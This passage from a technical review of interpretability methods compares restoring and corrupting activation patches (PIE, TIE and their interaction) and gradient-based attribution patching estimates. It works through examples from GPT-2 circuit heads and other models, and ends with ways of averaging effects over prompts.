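The bound can show that an interaction is small, but not that it is large. Even if the component and the bypass both change a lot, they may affect the outcome through separate parts of the later layers, in which case their effects add.

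### When the interaction vanishes

The INT is exactly zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. The bypass rarely does, because the stream at the altered token already differs before the first layer.

The INT is also zero if the effects of changing the component and changing the bypass are additive. This happens whenever the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) over the range between the four runs.

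Additive effects are common in the artificial models that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. It stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can interact with the bypass only if a later operation combines that variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

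Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection of such test models. In 99 of them, the INT was below 0.00001 in size for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where the patch changed the output. A scoring method can therefore do well on these models whether it restores or corrupts, so its success gives little evidence about which direction to use on a trained language model.

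Whether effects add also depends on the outcome measure. Suppose the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's is 1 on the corrupted prompt, 2 after a restoring patch, 3 after a corrupting patch and 6 on the clean prompt. The INT is then 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Logit differences are the logarithms of these ratios, so the INT computed from them is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. Ban and colleagues measure effects as log odds ratios and Vig and colleagues use the probability ratio itself, so a component could show an interaction under one measure and none under the other.

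### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged each head's PIE and TIE over the prompts of several tasks. They ranked the heads by each average and compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" and should continue it with a number above 17.

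| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Correlation of PIE and TIE ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | As in Vig and colleagues' study | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlations for greater-than and for unrelated names were even lower in larger models. They fell to 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

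These correlations give the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few at the top, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the important heads differ. But they do differ in GPT-2 small, where, with unrelated names, the top ten heads by PIE and the top ten by TIE have only four in common (7.3, 7.9, 8.10 and 10.0).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two prompts. Similar prompts change the component and its bypass only slightly, which keeps the INT small. They give the same explanation for why Vig and colleagues saw little interaction in attention heads, since the prompts in that comparison differed by a single pronoun.

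But averaging can produce the same agreement without any similarity. Suppose a dataset contains each pair of prompts in both orders, and the outcome is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Corrupting a component in one order then gives the same run as restoring it in the other, as Pearl's result for reverse changes implies. The two scores are also equal, because the right and wrong answers swap when the prompts do. The average PIE over both orders therefore equals the average TIE. An INT of +1 in one order becomes −1 in the other, so the average is zero however strong the interaction is on each pair.

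Agreement and name-swap datasets come close to this arrangement if they include changes in both directions. The other three tasks do not, because their clean and corrupted prompts are of different kinds. Greater-than is a good test of the two explanations because its prompts differ only in the last two digits of one year, which is as small an edit as changing a noun from singular to plural. Its correlation is still only about half as high, which favours the averaging explanation, although a small edit can change the meaning a lot. Averaging the absolute value of the INT over pairs would help separate the two explanations, because opposite signs could no longer cancel.

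High agreement also does not show that either ranking is complete, since the name swap is the same corruption that hid the induction heads.

### Heads that one ranking misses

With unrelated names, the two rankings fail on different groups of heads. The table shows some of Vaidvanathan and colleagues' averages, in logits. Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the sums.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
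|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
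| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Name mover 9.9 has the largest PIE of any head. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by about 2.6, because its output already contains "Mary". Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Judged by the TIE alone, the head would seem to be a minor contributor.

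The result is worse for name mover 9.6, whose negative TIE ranks it third from the bottom, next to the heads that work against the right answer. Part of the reason may be that the negative name movers respond to 9.6. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that head 10.7 no longer hurts the answer once the name movers are disabled. If 10.7 partly cancels what 9.6 writes, corrupting 9.6 would also weaken that cancellation.

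The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. Almost all of their effect is INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that these heads' signal has nothing to act on in the corrupted prompt because no name is repeated there. The corrupted prompt also contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

S-inhibition heads also depend on context, but less uniformly. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 are in the top ten by PIE, while head 8.6 has a PIE slightly below zero.

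The direction makes little difference for the negative name movers, because both scores are strongly negative. Head 10.7 does somewhat less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one, which makes its INT positive. The induction heads also have a positive INT, although their role is very different, so the sign of the INT is informative only together with the PIE.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the TIE ranks backup heads too low. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by TIE. However, only head 9.0, at 128th, falls outside the top 26 by TIE. The other three are 15th, 20th and 21st. The omission of name mover 9.6 is more serious than that of head 9.0.

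Of the 26 known circuit heads, 19 are in the top 26 by TIE and 14 are in the top 26 by PIE. Together, the two lists include 23. The other three, 10.7, 11.10 and backup head 11.2, have clearly negative scores in both directions, so a researcher would find them by also checking the bottom of either ranking. Combining the lists also brings in more heads from outside the circuit, so it makes sense to look at both without accepting every head that either one selects.

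These figures are averages, and the effect varies widely between individual prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The averages are precise only because the sample contains 1,000 pairs.

A similar disagreement appears outside language models. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Removing head 2 from the first layer had about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer, but restoring head 2 helped most in a different layer. For heads 0 and 1, both measures peaked in the same late layers. The study measured necessity by ablation instead of a corrupting patch, so its comparison is close but not identical to the one between TIE and PIE.

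### Sorting connections by running both patches

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement between corrupting and restoring patches to classify the edges of a circuit. They run a search once with each kind of patch. Edges that only the corrupting search selects belong to an AND gate, where a receiver needs all of its inputs. Edges that only the restoring search selects belong to an OR gate, where any one input is enough. Edges that both searches select belong to an ADDER gate, where the inputs contribute separately.

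Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver and measuring the change in the output distribution. The results were as expected from the labels. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge did very little. The inputs to an OR gate also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions.

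The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If both keep 200, an edge ranked 190th by one search and 210th by the other is labeled as part of an AND or OR gate even if its two scores are nearly equal. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the same number of edges in both searches, but any cutoff leaves borderline cases. The INT avoids this because it is continuous, so an edge with nearly equal scores has an INT near zero.

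Searching with both restoring and corrupting patches gave circuits whose removal damaged the model more, so they contained more of what the model uses and gave a fuller account of the mechanism. But they were no more faithful than circuits found with corrupting patches alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

### Should a study report the interaction or remove it?

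Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise researchers to report the INT and use it as a diagnostic. The two obvious ways to remove it both lose information. Ranking by PIE excludes the interaction by definition, but drops eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads from the top 26. Making the prompts more alike can shrink the interaction, but it can also hide the heads whose effect is mostly INT, as the name swap shows.

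The advice follows *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which argues that an interaction often corresponds to a real process. For example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals and does no further harm. The inflammation matters only while its cause is present, so its effect is all INT. High doses of radiation damage the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so that effect is all PIE. The induction heads resemble the inflammation, because their signal matters only when the rest of the clean prompt is present.

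The comparison doesn't help interpret the large negative INT of name mover 9.9, because all of Ikram and VanderWeele's examples have positive interactions. A negative INT suggests that other parts of the model can do the same work, but it doesn't identify those parts. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are knocked out.

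Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret their INT values because earlier work had established what the heads in this circuit do. They warn that the INT will be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across many components. In such a model, a large INT is still a reliable sign that a component's score depends on the context, but it doesn't explain why. The INT also depends on the pair of prompts and the outcome measure, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

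Adding the second direction almost doubles the number of runs. For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, it rises from 146 to 290 for the heads and from 36,866 to 73,730 for the neurons. Finding out which heads interact requires patching every pair of heads together, which takes another 10,296 runs for each pair of prompts.

Restoring only the heads with the highest TIEs would take less compute, but it would miss heads such as backup head 9.0, whose TIE is near zero. If there is enough compute, it is better to run both patches on every component and report the PIE and the TIE side by side, along with the average absolute INT over pairs. If there is only enough for one direction, corrupting is better for finding the early heads that detect a pattern in the prompt, and restoring is better for finding the late heads that write the answer.

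## Estimating indirect effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so the number of runs grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. The heads of GPT-2 small take only 146 runs, but scoring its neurons separately at each of 14 tokens takes about 516,000. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron positions for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over 100 prompt pairs multiplies each of these figures by 100.

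Attribution patching estimates all the scores for a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass starts from the outcome Y and computes its gradient, which is how fast Y changes with small changes in each activation. Training uses the same calculation, so standard deep-learning software already provides it.

### Gradient times activation difference

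Let δ = M(x) − M(x') be the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations. If Y depended on the activation linearly, the slope times δ would give the exact effect of a patch. Attribution patching assumes that it does:

TIE ≈ ∇Y(x) · δ

PIE ≈ ∇Y(x') · δ

Here ∇Y is the gradient of Y with respect to the component's activation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For one head at one token, there are 64 products. The two estimates use the same δ and differ only in which run the gradient comes from, so computing both takes one more backward pass.

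The difference between the two estimates is the interaction term plus an error. In the earlier example with Ψ(z) = z², the component moved the stream by 2 and its bypass moved it by 3. The exact PIE was 4, the TIE 16 and the INT 12. The slope of z² is 2z, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 10 in the clean one. Multiplying each slope by the component's step of 2 gives estimates of 0 for the PIE and 20 for the TIE. The difference of 20 is the INT of 12 plus an error of 8 from the curvature along the component's own step. The average of the two estimates is 10, which is also the average of the exact PIE and TIE, because the errors cancel. They cancel whenever the curvature is constant.

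### Two curves that defeat the estimate

Suppose Y = a², where a is a single activation, and a patch changes a from 1 to 0. The true change in Y is −1. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate is −2, which is too large in magnitude because the curve flattens as a approaches 0. If the patch instead changes a from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0 because the slope at a = 0 is 0, although Y rises by 1.

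Now let Y be a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and let the patch move a from 6 to 0. Y falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015.

In a ranking of components, underestimating an effect does more harm than overestimating it. A researcher who measures the top candidates exactly will soon notice an overrated component, but won't measure an underrated one because it never makes the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on these false negatives.

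A poorly chosen outcome measure can make every estimate zero. The KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero with respect to every activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided KL divergence for this reason and used task-specific measures such as the logit difference. Estimates for restoring patches don't have this problem, because they use the gradient from the corrupted run.

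### Edges, and an early check

Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to edges. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the estimated loss from corrupting the edge is

edge score = ∇Y(x) · [u(x) − u(x')]

where the gradient is now with respect to the input of v and counts only routes that pass through v. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all receivers. The 9,504 edges between heads in GPT-2 small, which need 19,010 runs of path patching, therefore take no more passes than a single edge. By the chain rule, the estimates for all the edges leaving a component, including those to MLPs and the output, always add up to the component's own estimate, unlike exact edge scores.

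Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact edge patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The correlation was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That reading is doubtful, because a weak correlation flattens the line whichever variable is regressed on the other. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, swapping the variables would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, and by the same reasoning the exact effects would be about twice as large as the estimates.

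For edges whose estimates were outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The outcome changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the starting slope exaggerated the effect, as it does for a². Even so, ranking edges by these rough estimates was better overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than ACDC, a search that uses exact patching.

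### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters for components with large exact effects but small estimated effects. They identified two causes of this discrepancy.

One is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of the product of query and key. The sigmoid example above therefore applies to a head that attends almost entirely to one token when a patch would halve that token's attention weight.

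Their remedy, the QK fix, calculates this step exactly. It puts the patched query or key into the attention formula, finds the new weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of Y with respect to them. In the example, the change in the weight becomes −0.50 instead of −0.015. Only the effect of the weights on later layers is still approximated. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for a given city's country, many of the underrated attention components were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights considerably. The QK fix produced most of the improvement there.

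The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the outcome directly and subtracts 1.8 through a later layer, so its exact effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the subtracted amount by 10%, the estimate is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the exact effect.

GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In a 24-layer model where the indirect route passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.02. GradDrop divides the sum by 23 to allow for the component's own layer, which gives 0.11. This is still not the exact effect and has lost its sign, but the component is now much more likely to be selected for exact measurement.

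The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is mixed. For the three neurons whose estimates GradDrop improved most, Kramár and colleagues report ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the cancellation explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

AtP\* combines the QK fix with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and then exactly measure the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives that don't use gradients, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP\* needed fewer still. AtP\* was only somewhat less effective when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated passages of text. GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs, because routes whose effects cancel on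 one pair often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair, the QK fix alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

When averaging over many pairs, they also take the absolute value of each estimate first. This stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but the result no longer estimates the AIE. For example, a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an AIE of 0 but a high score.

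### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope over the whole patch. For a corrupting patch,

TIE = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇Y(x, M(x') + tδ) dt

This is exact because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. For the sigmoid, the average slope at 5, 3 and 1 is 0.083, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.497, which is almost exactly the true change.

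However, moving one component at a time takes a forward and a backward pass for each point on each path, whereas exact patching takes only one forward pass per component. Researchers therefore move many components together. Learned features in the same layer at the same token don't feed into one another, so one path can move all of them. For edges, EAP-IG moves either all the senders or the prompt's input vectors together, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges.

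Moving components together changes the quantity being estimated. In the earlier example with two components, Y = AB when both are needed, Y = A + B − AB when either is enough, and Y = (A + B)/2 when each adds half. If A and B both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1, the slope of Y with respect to A is t in the first case, 1 − t in the second and ½ in the third. Each slope averages ½, so A scores ½ in all three cases, while its exact TIE is 1, 0 and ½ respectively. These joint scores add up to the total effect, but they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

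### A second-order correction

A slope misses the bending of the curve, so the obvious improvement is to measure the bending as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. If g is the gradient, H the Hessian and d the change that the patch makes to the activation, then

change in Y ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The Hessian is too large to write out, but computing the product Hd takes only a second backward pass, through the gradient calculation. For cases where a single step overshoots, the multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each. Under mild smoothness conditions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

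Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to judge the plain estimate. Their reliability score is

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |g·d|

A value near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a value near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The table shows the results of these methods for the two curves from earlier.

| Estimate of the change in Y | a², from 1 to 0 | Sigmoid, from 6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
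| Exact | −1 | −0.498 |
| Starting slope | −2 | −0.015 |
| Slope and curvature | −1 | −0.059 |
| Slope and curvature, three steps | −1 | −0.449 |
| Average slope at three points | −1 | −0.497 |
| Reliability score R | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The correction is exact for a², whose curvature is constant. On the sigmoid, R correctly gives a warning, but one correction recovers only about an eighth of the effect because the curve is also nearly straight at the starting point.

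The error can lower a head's rank, as it did for head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. On 50 indirect object prompts, the head's exact effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174, which ranked 27th. That left 4.11 just outside the top 26, a cutoff chosen because the known circuit has 26 heads. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. R was 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag unreliable estimates. They call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but in the circuit it is a previous-token head. Its signal reaches the answer through later heads' attention, so saturation could explain the underestimate. The other 25 heads in the exact top 26 were also in the estimated top 26.

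### How large the errors are

The type of component makes a large difference. The table gives Zhang and Wang's median relative errors.

| Component | Model | Plain estimate | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
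| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| MLP output of a layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

As the two rows for neurons show, measuring a neuron after its activation function rather than before avoids most of the error in a gradient estimate. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons there for this reason. The choice doesn't change the effect being estimated, because exact patching gives the same result whether the experimenter overwrites the neuron before or after the function.

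The same rows count against one of Zhang and Wang's main conclusions, that the error comes mostly from the network's later response and very little from the curvature at the component itself. The two measurements differ only in the neuron's own activation function, yet the error falls from 35% to 4%. Zhang and Wang support their conclusion with a correction based on local curvature that produced errors above 750%. But their formula for the correction, ½f″(z)δ² for a neuron with activation function f, leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects Y, a factor the chain rule requires. The correction's failure therefore doesn't show that local curvature is unimportant.

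Errors are larger for the heads that matter most. For the next table, Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divided that average by the range of the exact effects.

| Task and model | Plain | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
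| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps undid this increase, but the error remained at 18% and above 40% on factual prompts. Curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining error. Integrated gradients along a single head's path must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, yet its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The exact scores and the path calculations may differ in some other respect, such as numerical precision.

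Those figures also weaken a claim that the five-step correction beats integrated gradients while using 3.5 times less compute. The comparison uses the 35-point version of integrated gradients, but the 10-point version takes the same compute as the five-step correction and had slightly lower error. When Zhang and Wang themselves tested the methods at equal compute, they found no significant difference on seven of nine tasks.

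### When a correction costs more than a measurement

The correction for one component depends only on that component's own curvature, so each component needs its own Hessian–vector product. Zhang and Wang describe a faster version that computes every component's correction from one joint product. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. But a joint product also includes the curvature between components, which can make the estimate wrong. For example, if Y = AB and corruption changes each component from 1 to 0, corrupting A alone changes Y by −1. The plain estimate is also −1, but the joint product adds ½, giving an incorrect estimate of −½.

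These cross terms can be much larger than the terms the correction needs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two in Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task. The median ratio of a head's curvature with other heads to its own curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

Separate products avoid the cross terms but take more compute than exact patching, which needs only one forward pass per component. Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The methods in the table, except those in the first and last rows, improve the estimate or measure the effect only for selected neurons and keep the plain estimate, sometimes adjusted, for the rest. The error on indirect object prompts is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

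| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Exact patching of the largest AtP\* estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, 8 points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP, with 256 exact measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

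Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons took about seven times as long as a method that measured the indirect effects of 256 neurons exactly. Computing integrated gradients for 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336 neurons.

The reliability score R takes as much computation as the correction, because its numerator is the size of the correction. Calculating R for a component therefore provides what is needed to correct its estimate, so flagging components first saves computation only if the next step is a multi-step correction or an exact measurement. R is also an imperfect warning of large errors. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The same threshold flagged 40% of the components in that test and 7% in another test on the same model.

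### Learning the errors from a sample

Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses exact measurements to correct components that nobody has measured. On one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Compute the plain estimate for every neuron in a layer and divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from the groups, and find the median error of their estimates.
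3. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unmeasured.

This helps when many errors have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same running time for more exact measurements of the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the indirect object task.

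These percentages overstate the gain for a ranking, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their signed order unchanged. It can only move them relative to the measured neurons or, in a ranking by absolute size, change the order of positive effects relative to negative ones. Guided-AP and the simpler method both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. A researcher who wants only the largest effects can measure the neurons with the largest estimates and skip the sample.

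Over many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component, which can change how the components rank. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, then added each head's mean error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts. They left the estimates for unmeasured heads uncorrected.

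| Task | Result for average effects |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | Error fell by 75% to 79% in both models |
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5-7B | Error rose by 52% |
| Subject–verb agreement | No established improvement |

The bad result probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the measurements. On each calibration prompt, they measured heads with large estimates, so a head's recorded errors came from prompts where it seemed unusually important, and these can differ from its average error over all prompts. Even where the correction helped, it did not clearly make the estimates better at identifying the ten most important heads, and they project that it would save computation overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

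### Estimates designed for selecting edges

Some methods change the backward pass for a different purpose, to select a set of edges that preserves the model's behaviour. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from rules for passing credit back through the network. Kramár and colleagues mention a simpler change to the backward pass for attribution patching, which treats a normalisation layer's divisor as fixed.

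GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax. Suppose a head can get the same information from two tokens. If its attention to one falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other and the output hardly changes, so the gradient is small. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation.

For a single patch, the compensation really happens, so removing it can introduce an error. Zhang and Wang found that GIM gave worse estimates than plain attribution patching for the five most important heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, GIM raised the error from 18.1% to 54.7%. In another of their tests, which did not single out the most important heads, GIM lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore improve the typical estimate while making estimates for the most important heads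 worse.

A method like this can still be better for selecting edges, because a faithfulness test replaces everything outside the selected set at once, including parts that would otherwise compensate. If either of two components, A and B, is enough on its own, accurate estimates of both TIEs are 0, but a set that contains neither will fail the test. A score that ignores compensation is higher for both, so at least one is more likely to be selected.

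Zhang and Wang cite RelP as improving the faithfulness of circuit discovery. They left it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so their results don't show whether RelP has the same weakness on single heads.

### Close agreement in one model, none in another

The accuracy of gradient estimates on one model is a poor guide to their accuracy on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both models receive camera images and a written instruction, and a separate module produces the movements. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention outputs in the movement module, layer by layer. Their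 outcome measure was the difference between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The estimates would have ranked the layers almost correctly in GR00T N1.7, but they had no significant relation to the exact effects in π0.5. The worst errors came from swapped directions, which had the most positive estimates of any change even though exact patching gave a negative effect. Leaving these cases out raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect the cause is a threshold or saturation that appears only with directional changes. The models differ in too many ways to tell which part of the architecture is responsible, and a researcher could not have predicted the failure from the success in GR00T.

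### Screen, flag, verify

Zhang and Wang call their procedure "Screen–Flag–Fix". Given how much compute the corrections take, it is usually better to replace the last step with exact measurement, as Kramár and colleagues do.

1. **Screen.** Compute the plain estimate for every component. Take the gradient from the clean run for a TIE ranking and from the corrupted run for a PIE ranking. Measure neurons after their activation function, and use the QK fix for queries and keys. With only a few hundred heads, skip this step and patch them all.
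2. **Flag.** Select the components with the largest absolute estimates and continue well past the intended cutoff. A list of 40 heads would have included 4.11. Add queries and keys whose patches change the attention weights a lot, and components whose clean and corrupted gradients give very different estimates. Then add a random sample from the whole range of estimates, including the smallest.
3. **Verify.** Patch every selected component exactly and rank them by the results. Use the random sample to see how well the estimates agree with the exact effects in this model and on this task. If they agree as poorly as in π0.5, patch everything or choose larger units so that there are fewer to patch.

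Screening the 516,000 neuron positions in GPT-2 small in both directions takes four passes. Measuring the top 1,000 and a random 500 in one direction takes another 1,500 runs, about 0.3% of the full search.

A random sample of 500 could easily miss a few large effects among half a million positions. Kramár and colleagues offer a stronger check. They patch many random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. Each run provides information about every component, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect missing from the list. The test relies on effects roughly adding up when components are patched together, so the limit is least reliable where components can substitute for one another.

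## From single scores to a ranked list and a selected set

Patching gives each component one score per pair of prompts. To get from these scores to a claim such as "these 26 heads carry out the task", a researcher has to average the scores, rank the components, choose a cutoff, and check that the selected components together reproduce the behaviour. Each step can change the conclusion, even when every score is exact.

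### Averaging over prompts

The table compares the mean, which gives the average indirect effect (AIE), with three other summaries for four imaginary heads.

| Head | Effects on four pairs | Mean | Size of the mean | Mean size | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

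Each summary ranks a different head first. Head 2, which matters on only one pair, has the highest mean. Head 3, which consistently works against the behaviour, has the mean with the largest absolute value. Head 1 has the highest median.

Head 4 has a large effect on every pair, but its AIE is 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel. If the sign of its effect depended on some property of the prompts, such as which of the two names comes first, the head would be easy to understand, and averaging the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal its effect. Averaging the absolute values of the effects also reveals it, but loses its direction. With gradient estimates, averaging absolute values also raises every component's score, because random errors can no longer cancel.

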